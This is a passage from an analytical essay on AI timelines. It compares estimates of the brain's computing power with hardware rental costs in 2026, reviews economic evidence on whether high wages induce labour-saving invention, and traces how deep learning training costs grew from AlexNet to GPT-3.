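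To find *H*, AI Impacts converted its count of the brain's signals into 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 500 FLOP per signal. For that much computing to fit its $2.6 million budget for replacing a $100-an-hour worker, a dollar has to buy between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. In 2017 a dollar bought between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and that amount was growing by between 16% and 78% a year.

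If computing improves by 16% a year, the extreme values put the crossing anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. At 78% a year, the latest date is about 11 years in the future. AI Impacts repeated the calculation with full probability distributions and got a 20% to 40% chance that the crossing had already happened. It settled on 30%, with a 45% chance that the crossing was still to come but would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later. It said it was not confident in any of these numbers.

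AI Impacts also counted the lack of human-level AI so far as some evidence against the view that hardware matters much more than software.

### The case for a far more expensive brain

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that these estimates were far too low. Allyn-Feuer works on AI for a drug company, and Sanders, who trained in semiconductor physics, was then at OpenAI. They estimated the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ they were criticising.

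A factor of 1,000 came from the complexity of neurons. Researchers had trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron from the cortex, and the network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons. The other factor, 100, came from how often neurons compute. Neurons fire about once a second but could fire about 100 times a second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a neuron computes both when it fires and when it stays silent. They compared counting only the firings to measuring a file's size by counting only its 1s.

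They assumed that large buyers could rent an H100, Nvidia's AI chip, for $2.50 an hour and get 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s from it. A human-level system would then cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They wanted the total below $25, and suggested about $8 of that might go on computing, leaving the rest for training and robot bodies. Costs would therefore have to fall at least 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to cut them only 10- to 100-fold by 2043, since engineers were running out of ways to shrink transistors. The remaining savings would have to come from software that needs much less computing than a brain. They gave this a 16% chance, assuming people had already invented the necessary algorithms and a fast way to train them.

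Carlsmith's earlier work contains a good reply to much of this. He noted that the artificial network that imitates a neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he didn't adopt that figure because the network is one way of reproducing a neuron and others may need much less computing. Neurons are also noisy and often redundant, so a system that does the brain's job may not need to reproduce each of them exactly. The complaint about silent neurons is only partly fair to him, since his budget of up to a million FLOP/s per neuron was for computing whether the neuron should fire.

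The paper's case for slower progress in hardware is stronger. The paper reports that computing power per dollar rose about fourfold between Nvidia's 2017 and 2020 systems, but only about twofold between 2020 and 2023. Transistors per dollar did not rise in the second period.

### The same calculation in late 2026

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but its price and speed are well documented. It performs at most 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered 10¹⁵ an optimistic average for useful work. Spheron (2026), a chip rental company, charged $2.98 an hour to rent an H100 on 23 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of actual rentals in mid-October, and $3.53 for the median advertised price. So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $3 an hour, including electricity and the rental company's profit.

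Some customers pay much more, about $6.88 an hour at Amazon and $12.29 at Microsoft, according to Spheron. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing power, so prices may be falling. Newer chips are somewhat better value. Lambda, another rental company, listed Nvidia's B200 at $4.99 an hour when its H100 cost $2.99. If the B200 is a little over twice as fast, as Nvidia's specifications suggest, it would cut the costs below by about a quarter.

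The dates in the table come from purchase prices spread over three years of continuous use. The 2009 price is Hall's, the 2015 price is Grace's, and the 2017, 2020 and 2023 prices are Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's for complete Nvidia systems, assuming those systems run at half their listed speed. On this basis, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $95 an hour in 2009, $100 in 2015, $14 in 2017, $3.40 in 2020 and $1.70 in 2023. Electricity would add roughly a tenth to these costs. Where the table gives a range of years, the cost crossed the threshold between two of these five years.

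| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Hourly cost, late 2026 (rented) | Below $100 | Below $25 | Below $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $0.09 | by 2009 | by 2009 | by 2009 |
| Hall, upper figure | 10¹⁴ | $0.30 | by 2009 | by 2009 | 2015–2017 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | $3 | about 2009 | 2015–2017 | 2017–2020 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $30 | 2017–2020 | 2020–2023 if bought, not yet if rented | not yet |
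| Bostrom (1998) | 10¹⁷ | $300 | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| AI Impacts, upper figure | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | $1,000 | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| Emulation, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $3,000 | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | $300,000 to $3 million | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| Emulation, electrophysiology | 10²² | $30 million | not yet | not yet | not yet |
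| Emulation, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $30 billion | not yet | not yet | not yet |

AI Impacts' lower figure is the same as Kurzweil's. Part of the price drop between 2015 and 2017 comes from a change in what counts as an operation, from arithmetic on longer, more precise numbers to arithmetic on the shorter numbers that neural networks can use. If human-level software needed the longer numbers, some of the later dates would be too early.

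The table also provides a way to update AI Impacts' 30% estimate. At 2023 prices, a complete H100 system supplies about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ useful FLOP/s per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost exactly in the middle of the range AI Impacts thought was needed to compete with a $100-an-hour human. By AI Impacts' method, there is a roughly even chance that hardware has passed the threshold.

These dates count against the pure form of the hardware argument, in which human-level AI arrives once a rich laboratory has a big enough machine. Carlsmith notes that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. This exceeds every estimate in the table up to AI Impacts' upper figure. Either the brain does more computing than any of these estimates, or getting enough computing power to run a human-level system was not the main difficulty.

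The incentive premise allows more time, because Shulman and Sandberg gave the software two decades to follow cheap hardware. If "cheap" means $25 an hour, the two decades end by 2029 on Moravec's estimate, between 2035 and 2037 on Carlsmith's central figure, and in the early 2040s on Kurzweil's if the hardware is bought. The two decades haven't started on Bostrom's estimate or any higher one. The lack of human-level AI in 2026 is therefore awkward for someone who accepts Moravec's figure, but not yet a problem on Carlsmith's.

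The low costs in the table also reflect only computing speed and ignore how much memory a system needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take 2,250 to 4,000 H100s, at a cost of about $7,000 to $12,000 an hour. A human-level system might need far less storage, and if its stored numbers stay fixed, many copies can share them. But a system that stored as much information as a brain and kept changing it as it learned would cost far more than the break-even price, even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough to run it.

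*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay from 2026, estimates that an emulated human would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Memory may account for much of that cost. By the essay's figures, a description of the brain's wiring comes to about two petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 27,000 H100s. The emulation might run five times as fast as a living brain, which would lower the cost of an hour's worth of human thinking to $4,000 to $16,000, still a very expensive way to replace a worker.

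### Which hardware forecasts came true

Forecasts about the largest machines were accurate. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, within the decade he had allowed. Fugaku passed Bostrom's higher estimate in 2020, about the middle of the range of dates his figures implied.

Forecasters who made low estimates of the brain's computing power were right that hardware to match it would become cheap. In 2009 Hall expected the hardware to cost "a few hundred, or at most a few thousand" dollars by 2020. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), in an update for November 2017, puts the cheapest graphics processors at $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. At that price, matching Hall's estimate of the brain cost $300 to $3,000 and matching Moravec's cost about $900, so the $1,000 brain-scale hardware Moravec had predicted was more or less available by the start of the 2020s,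 when he had expected it. These prices are for the processor alone, running at its top speed, and a complete computer would cost more.

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by around 2020, according to the Foresight Institute, but that forecast failed. By his own estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second, the processors alone would have cost about $300,000 at the lowest price of 2017. Ten H100s still cost $250,000 to $350,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron. Hall had endorsed Kurzweil's schedule for the hardware, but his estimate of the brain's computing power was 100 to 1,000 times lower.

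Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough hardware for a spiking-network emulation in 2019, based on the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042, based on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was much too early, since the thousand H100s needed now cost $25 million to $35 million without their servers. The 2042 date still looks reasonable. If computing per dollar improves by 27% a year, the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report for 2020 to 2023, the price will fall to $1 million in about 2040.

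Grace predicted that the amount of computing Kurzweil estimated a brain needs would cost $100 an hour by 2019, which was about right. She also predicted that the computing for a spiking-network emulation of a brain would cost $100 an hour in 2027. It still rents for about $3,000 an hour, so that prediction will probably be wrong.

Kurzweil also expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029. Hall thought 2029 was probably the latest date and expected the software sooner. He believed that, with enough effort, programmers could already make a machine do most of what a person can, and that the hard part was building one that could learn to do those things by itself.

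## Whether high wages lead people to invent labour-saving machines

By several estimates of the brain's computing power, a machine that matches it has for years cost less than a worker. The incentive premise holds that this price difference will lead people to write the missing software. It is a special case of induced innovation, the idea that prices influence what people invent. John Hicks stated the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he called a change in the relative prices of inputs such as labour and capital "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He meant invention that uses less of whichever input has become more expensive.

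*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) describes how historians have used labour costs to explain the use of machines. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Robert Allen argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in high-wage Britain but slowly in France and India, where the labour it saved was worth less. Mark Elvin suggested that Chinese spinners abandoned a sophisticated fourteenth-century spinning wheel because labour was so cheap. These cases are better evidence about who used a machine than about why someone invented it, and the incentive premise requires evidence on both questions.

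### Salter's objection and Acemoglu's answer

W. E. G. Salter argued in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that high wages give nobody a reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular, unless engineers find those easier. A firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which of them falls. When wages rise, it welcomes a machine that saves labour, but it also welcomes one that saves the same amount of money on fuel.

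Salter was right about what firms want, but the size of a cost still matters. Suppose a product takes $60 of labour and $40 of fuel. Saving a tenth of the labour is worth $6, the same as saving 15% of the fuel. If wages then rise by a quarter, saving a tenth of the labour is worth $7.50, the same as saving almost 19% of the fuel. Labour is a very large cost across the economy, so firms still have plenty of incentive to replace it. Part of the objection stands, because difficulty counts as much as value. A firm will take an easy fuel saving over a hard labour saving, and it may also find cheaper ways to need fewer workers, such as dropping products that require a lot of them.

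Acemoglu asked whether scarce labour speeds up technological advance overall. It could do the opposite, because fewer workers means fewer users for a new tool, and high wages leave firms with less profit. His answer depends on what the technology does to the value of an extra worker. He writes output as *G(L, Z, θ)*, where *L* is labour, *Z* is everything else that goes into production, and *θ* is the level of technology. Technology is "strongly labor saving" if improving it reduces the extra output that one more worker would add:

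*∂²G / ∂L∂θ < 0*

In that case, scarce labour encourages technological advance. If better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, scarce labour discourages it.

One of his examples shows how large the effect might be. Raising *θ* moves tasks from workers to machines, and inventors choose its level by weighing the benefit against the cost of research. With capital and land fixed at 1, they choose *θ = 1 − L^(1/3)*, and the wage is *L^(−1/3)*. If the labour supply, *L*, is 1/64, then *θ* is 3/4 and the wage is 4. A minimum wage of 5, which is 25% higher, raises *θ* by about 7%, to 4/5, and cuts employment by almost half, to 1/125. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a higher wage can increase invention, as Hicks expected, without increasing it much.

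In the production formulas that economists use most often, better technology makes workers more valuable, and scarce labour therefore slows technological progress. Acemoglu thought the long rise in wages made this the more plausible description of technology in general, though he showed that labour-saving inventions can also accompany rising wages. In models where machines take over tasks one after another, scarce labour tends to speed up progress. Human-level AI would be an extreme case of machines taking over tasks, so Acemoglu's theory favours the incentive premise. It offers less support for the premise when AI tools mainly help people do their existing jobs.

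### Taking up a machine that already exists

From 1942 to 1964, the bracero agreements let Mexican labourers work on American farms for a season at a time. At its height in the 1950s, the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

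They calculated how much wages should have risen in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal farm workers. The rise should have been about 12% if farmers could not adjust, and 3% if farmers could buy more equipment but not change their methods or crops. In fact, wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and farmers there did not hire noticeably more Americans.

Tomato growers in California switched to machines instead. A harvester that roughly doubled the amount each worker could pick had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. They adopted it rapidly once the braceros left, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not. This supports the incentive premise for the adoption of machines. It does not show that the labour shortage caused the invention, because the harvester already existed while braceros were plentiful,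 though its inventors may have expected the programme to end.

No comparable machine existed for most of the other crops that depended on braceros, such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus. Clemens and colleagues tracked six such crops and found large, lasting falls in output for five of them, relative to states that had not used braceros. Growers suddenly had a strong reason to want a machine, but for years many of them responded by growing less. The incentive premise describes a similar situation, in which the software is missing and everybody would profit from having it.

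*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies an earlier loss of farm labour. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. Landowners in the region relied on low-paid black workers and tried hard to keep them, sometimes by force. Many left anyway, after abuse in the refugee camps destroyed any trust they had. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties, relative to similar counties nearby, and it did not recover.

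Farmers in the flooded counties had replaced their lost equipment by 1930, and by 1940 they had substantially more of it than farmers elsewhere. But the change was slow. Hornbeck and Naidu's estimates imply only about 0.04 extra tractors per farm in 1940, 0.17 in 1954 and 0.62 in 1970, and the later figures may partly reflect other differences between the counties. Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to encourage new inventions, so their results are about the adoption of existing machines.

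Their account of the South before the flood complicates the incentive premise. Tractors could already do much of the work of planting and cultivating cotton, but picking it still required people. Planters hired workers for the whole year to be sure of having them at harvest, so machines for the other tasks saved little. Bostrom expected AI to pay off at every step along the way, but the cotton farms suggest that some steps may pay poorly until a machine can do the last remaining task in the job, which would also make the earlier steps more valuable.

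Landowners did not welcome either labour shortage. Hornbeck and Naidu found no large immediate rise in the value of flooded farmland, as there would have been if mechanisation had made its owners richer. Growers also fought to keep the bracero programme. This is consistent with the incentive premise, since employers wanted cheap labour and a cheap artificial worker would provide it. But a machine that firms adopt because labour has become expensive may be a poor substitute for the cheap workers they had before.

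### Inventing a new one

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used the end of the bracero programme to study invention. He searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment and assigned 2,563 of them, from 1948 to 1985, to sixteen crops. Foreign workers had supplied 55% of the seasonal labour for lettuce but only 2% for tobacco. If labour shortages encourage invention, patents should have increased more for crops like lettuce.

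After the programme ended, the number of patents for a crop rose by 3.3% for each additional percentage point of its labour that had been foreign. A crop one standard deviation more exposed gained about 71% more patents, or roughly three a year on top of an average of four. As expected, the increase was concentrated in the work that used the most labour. Patents for harvesting, which took about half of the labour on these crops, rose strongly with exposure, but patents for working the soil, which took much less, did not.

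The increase reached its full size within three or four years, which is fast for research. San inferred that some of the inventions were already finished or nearly so, and that the shortage gave their inventors a "nudge". But patenting stayed high for at least fifteen years, so the shortage probably led to new inventions too. The extra inventions did not make up for the lost workers, since farms in the counties most exposed to the change lost value and had not regained it by 1982.

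Other researchers have looked for the same effect in factories. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied 3,236 firms that patented machinery between 1997 and 2011. These firms mostly sell machines to other manufacturers, so what should matter to them is the wages their customers pay. The study worked as follows:

1. The researchers identified categories of machinery in which unusually many patents used words such as "robot", "numerical control" or "labor", and counted patents in those categories as automation.
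2. They estimated where each firm's customers were from the countries in which it had sought patents before 1995.
3. They combined these locations with wages in 41 countries to estimate the labour costs of each firm's customers in each year.
4. They compared changes in those costs with the firm's patents two years later.

A 1% rise in the wages of low-skilled workers at a firm's customers led to between 2% and 5% more automation patents by that firm. The result held for wages outside the firm's home country alone, which a domestic tax reform, for example, would not affect. The number of other machinery patents by the same firms hardly changed, so they were not just inventing more in general.

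Policy changes had similar effects. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labour and lowered its cost, especially for low-skilled work. Foreign firms that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation inventions than those that depended on it less. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) studied a policy that assigned immigrants to particular places in Germany, and found that local inventors produced less automation technology where the policy increased the supply of labour.

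In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that ageing makes middle-aged workers scarce, and that these workers do much of the manual work in factories. Countries that were ageing faster installed more robots and produced more patents for robots and computer-controlled machine tools. As Hémous and colleagues point out, the patent evidence comes from comparing whole countries, which makes it less convincing than comparisons between firms. Countries that age quickly may differ in other ways that matter, such as how many cars they make. Still, the studies of crops, firms, localities and countries agree, and together make a good case that expensive or scarce labour causes some labour-saving invention.

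One result makes the firm study harder to apply to AI, however. When the wages of customers' high-skilled workers rose by 1%, automation patents fell by roughly as much as they rose when low-skilled wages went up by 1%. This is probably because factories need skilled people to use automated machines, so higher pay for them makes the machines less attractive. Human-level AI would replace the skilled workers too, which should reverse the effect, but nobody can infer its size from patents for machine tools. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, which announced the study's publication in 2025, reports that the researchers want more work on how high-skill wages affect newer technologies such as AI.

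### Improvements and breakthroughs

Most patents cover modest improvements. San gives the example of a 1973 patent titled "Grape Harvester", which improved an existing kind of harvester. Researchers often judge a patent's importance by its later citations. When San weighted patents by citations, his main estimate fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, which would suggest that the extra inventions were slightly less important than usual. But when he used each crop's distance from Mexico to predict its reliance on braceros, the weighted estimate was higher than the unweighted one. It is therefore unclear from his data whether labour shortages lead to important inventions or only to more of the ordinary kind.

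David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg had already criticised a broader version of the claim in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They reviewed studies often cited as proof that market demand drives innovation, and argued that the studies used "demand" so loosely that it could mean almost any human need. People have always had more needs than inventors could meet, so a need cannot explain why an invention appeared in one decade and not another. Mowery and Rosenberg thought the state of science and technology also mattered, because it determines what inventors can make and how much it costs them to try.

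Studies that begin with successful inventions have a related problem. Every successful invention has buyers, so demand will appear to have caused all of them. The sample leaves out inventions that people wanted just as much but nobody managed to make.

The newer studies avoid much of this criticism. They measure a definite change in wages or the supply of labour, and compare crops or firms that the change affected to different degrees. But this comparison can exclude other influences on invention. Hémous and colleagues, for instance, adjust for anything that affects a whole industry in a given year, which removes the effect of discoveries that make inventing easier for all its firms. This is the right way to isolate the effect of wages, but it means the study cannot show how much wages matter compared with those discoveries, which is the main point in dispute for human-level AI.

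Employers have always wanted cheaper labour, so that wish alone cannot explain why human-level AI should arrive in the 2020s or the 2040s. In the hardware argument, the falling price of computers explains the timing. But cheaper computers change what inventors can make as well as what they can earn. If AI improves soon after hardware becomes cheap, the cause may be that researchers can finally run the experiments they need, as Moravec believed, and wages may have had little to do with it.

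### How much the inventor keeps

An invention is usually worth far less to its maker than to everyone else. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all the rest going to consumers.

He used productivity growth in American businesses outside farming to measure the total gain from innovation. He then calculated how much of that gain became profit beyond the normal return on capital, rather than reaching customers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

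A calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an invention saves the world $100 a year indefinitely. If we discount future money at 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,100 today. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, but that income shrinks by a fifth every year, so all of it is worth only about $24 today, or 2.2% of the value of the savings.

The estimate is an average over a whole economy and depends on several assumptions. Some productivity growth comes from ideas that nobody tried to sell, which makes innovators appear to collect less of their rewards than they do. The owner of a product that is hard to copy could keep much more than average. AI developers might keep much more if training a competing system is very expensive, or much less if several companies offer similar systems and undercut one another.

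In the invented example near the start, a developer that kept the whole gap between wages and running costs took in $2 billion a year. If it kept only Nordhaus's average share, it would take in $44 million. The money available for research is therefore much smaller than the full gap between wages and computing costs.

The share is probably even smaller for the basic discoveries that human-level AI might require. A company can charge for a finished system, but once it publishes an idea about how machines learn, or an employee takes the idea elsewhere, competitors can use it for free. Private investors therefore have a much weaker reason to pay for the general theory that Solomonoff thought was missing than for products based on it, which is consistent with his complaint about expert systems.

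### A prize as large as all paid work

Even a tiny share of the value of all paid work would be an enormous reward. If AI did work worth $10 trillion a year more than it cost to run, 2.2% of that surplus would be $220 billion a year. Its value to an investor depends on when it arrives and how likely it is. If an investor sees a 5% chance of success in twenty years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the first year's $220 billion is worth about $1.6 billion today. If the same investor comes to see a 50% chance of success in five years, it is worth about $68 billion, so the incentive is more than forty times as strong for the same reward. Much of the incentive therefore depends on investors seeing progress towards the software, which they can do only after somebody has paid for the early work.

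The measured response is not a reliable guide to the effect of a prize this large. If a 1% rise in wages produces between 2% and 5% more automation patents, then extrapolating to a doubling of wages gives between 4 and 32 times as many patents. But after the adjustments in the firm study, customers' wages typically differed by only about 3% from what the researchers would otherwise expect, far less than a doubling. A much larger response would also need many more capable researchers, and progress would slow wherever each discovery has to wait for the one before.

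The incentive may also weaken as AI takes over more work. San noted that if plentiful labour discourages automation, early AI systems that free up workers or lower wages will reduce the reward for building better ones. Suppose an artificial worker costs $5 an hour to run and the human wage is $25. If competition from AI pushes the wage down to $15, the most a customer would save by switching falls from $20 an hour to $10. The last jobs may therefore be less profitable to automate than the first, unless the workers who hold them remain scarce and well paid.

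The existing evidence is most useful for cases where a workable method already exists. Tomato growers bought machines almost immediately once there was such a method, and inventors of harvesting equipment increased their output within a few years. If AI researchers already know roughly how to build a system that can replace a worker, two decades is more than enough time for high wages to bring about the remaining development and adoption. If they don't, a better comparison is with lettuce and strawberry growers, who had a strong incentive to mechanise in 1965 but could not buy a machine.

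## Deep learning and the cost of training, 2012 to 2023

From 2012 onwards, AI researchers had a workable method that got better as they spent more on it, which the lettuce growers of 1965 had lacked. The method was deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the millions of internal numbers, or parameters, of a many-layered neural network to reduce its errors on a set of examples. People still write the training program, but it can be fairly short, and training produces most of what the finished system can do, so buying computers became a way to get software. But training a brain-sized system would take far larger computers than the ones Moravec had priced, which were just big enough to run it.

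### Two gaming cards

Before deep learning, researchers often had no good way to use extra computing power. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the example of Netflix's contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. The team had enough computing power to train all these models, but nobody knew how to get a better result by putting that computation into one large model, because wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not work.

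Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, got a deep neural network to work in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network, now called AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two Nvidia video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers expected that faster graphics processors and more data would be enough to improve the results.

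Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 1-MIPS computer, the kind that ran most AI programs until 1990, performs about 2.3 million FLOP/s by the conversion given earlier. It would have needed nearly 7,000 years to do the training. The 1991 Intel machine, running at its full speed of 8.6 billion operations per second, would have needed almost two years. McCarthy's test of running a program overnight on a slow computer doesn't help when the program has to be trained first.

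Yann LeCun had already used the basic method in 1989 to train similar networks to read handwritten digits. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful algorithms decades earlier, and that these became competitive only with more computing power. This is good evidence for the weaker form of the low-effort claim, that people tried but their machines were inadequate. But earlier researchers also lacked the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, which dates from 2009, and some newer techniques for training deep networks that the Toronto group used.

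### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Training runs then grew quickly. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI later judged this growth rate too high. The 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

In 2020, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, which means training compute doubled roughly every five months. By the prices given earlier, computing became at most about thirty times cheaper over the same period. The remaining factor of about 20,000 came from using more chips for longer. Training compute therefore grew mostly because budgets rose, whereas in the classic hardware argument falling prices make a fixed amount of computing affordable.

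One reason to raise a budget was that the results had become predictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and measured their "loss", which is how badly they predict the next piece of text. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a simple rule:

*loss ∝ C^(−0.05)*

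where *C* is training compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. These are poor returns, but they held over a huge range, so a laboratory could run small experiments and estimate what a much larger run would achieve. The rule does not say what a given loss is worth to an employer. It did reduce the risk that a large run would be wasted, and an investor's willingness to pay depends heavily on that risk.

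GPT-3 also shows how much training a model differs from running it. The model, described by Tom Brown and colleagues in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

1. **Running.** The model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. That is 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people read, it needs 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.
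2. **Training.** Working out how to adjust the parameters roughly triples the cost to six operations per parameter per token. The total is 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

If we ignore memory, a machine with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could run eight copies of GPT-3 at that speed. The same machine would take about 330 years to train GPT-3, which was well short of human level. A machine with Carlsmith's central estimate would take ten years. Training it in a month requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 4,000 times Moravec's estimate and 120 times Carlsmith's.

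Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could not have been expected to foresee this in 1988, when most AI programs ran as their authors wrote them and the idea of using far more computing power to train a program than to run it was still to come. In 1998 Moravec made a thousandfold allowance for training, which was the right idea but too small. Training GPT-3 in a month takes a computer about 35,000 times as powerful as the one that runs a single copy.

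### The amount of hardware and the kind

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI, researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but it eventually held them back, and general methods that could use ever more computing did better. Sutton thought the two methods that could do this were search and learning.

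Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks struggled for decades partly because ordinary processors do calculations one after another, and they succeeded once graphics processors could do thousands of multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a Stanford group trained networks of the same size on three machines with graphics processors.

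The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, fits Hooker's account well. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Earlier language networks processed one word after another, while a transformer in training processes all the words of a passage in parallel, which makes fuller use of a graphics processor.

Sutton and Hooker agree that hardware came first and the successful methods followed, as Moravec had expected, but they differ on how far anyone can predict the result from a price trend. The total amount of computing is a reasonable guide to progress if Sutton is right. If Hooker is, a forecaster also needs to know what kind of chips people will build and for whom, because a billion operations of the wrong kind may be of very little use. Sutton's examples are all fields where the method that used more computing eventually won, so they don't show how many other methods would have done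 as well on other machines. Hooker's account better explains the timing around 2012. Total computing power had been growing steadily for decades, but a particular kind of it had recently become cheap and easy to program.

### Who paid

Gamers paid for the development of the chips later used to train neural networks. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both involve applying the same calculation to many pieces of data at once. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let people program its graphics processors for other work, but it still earned most of its money from graphics. Its sales to data centres first overtook its sales to gamers in mid-2020, just after GPT-3 came out.

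Much of the early research ran on academic grants, including a small Canadian programme on neural networks that Hinton led from 2004. After AlexNet, the money came largely from advertising. Google bought the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed, and Facebook hired LeCun to start a laboratory. Both companies earned roughly 90% or more of their revenue from advertisements, and they wanted better search, speech recognition and ranking of posts. Google began designing its own AI chip after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double.

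Few of these uses replaced paid workers, since no company could have employed people to rank billions of posts a day. Driverless cars were the main exception. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in 2014 that rides were expensive because customers were paying for the driver as well as the car. Uber spent heavily on replacing drivers, but in 2020 it gave its self-driving unit to another company and invested in that company as part of the deal. The project had the clearest motive to save on wages, but it used neural networks developed elsewhere and still had not paid off.

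Some of the most important laboratories had other motives. DeepMind's founders wanted to "solve intelligence". Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders started it partly because they worried about what would happen if somebody else built human-level AI first.

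The prospect of automating paid work was part of the motivation for developing AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2019, after researchers had already shown that deep learning worked, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, because it needed billions of dollars for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

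Of the three reasons for expecting software to follow hardware, the one about experiments best fits the record from 2012 to 2020. Researchers improved their methods as their computers became more powerful, and it made little difference whether a machine cost less than a worker. Profit mattered a great deal, but it came mostly from games and advertisements. The incentive premise therefore fits poorly as an explanation of how the software began. This record does not settle whether the prospect of replacing labour motivated later spending.

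### Cotra's biological anchors

If training is the main cost, the natural next step is to redo the hardware argument for training AI instead of running it. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, and asked for comments on the result in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She was forecasting "transformative AI", with effects at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), the test is economic growth about ten times faster. Transformative AI overlaps with human-level AI but is not the same thing.

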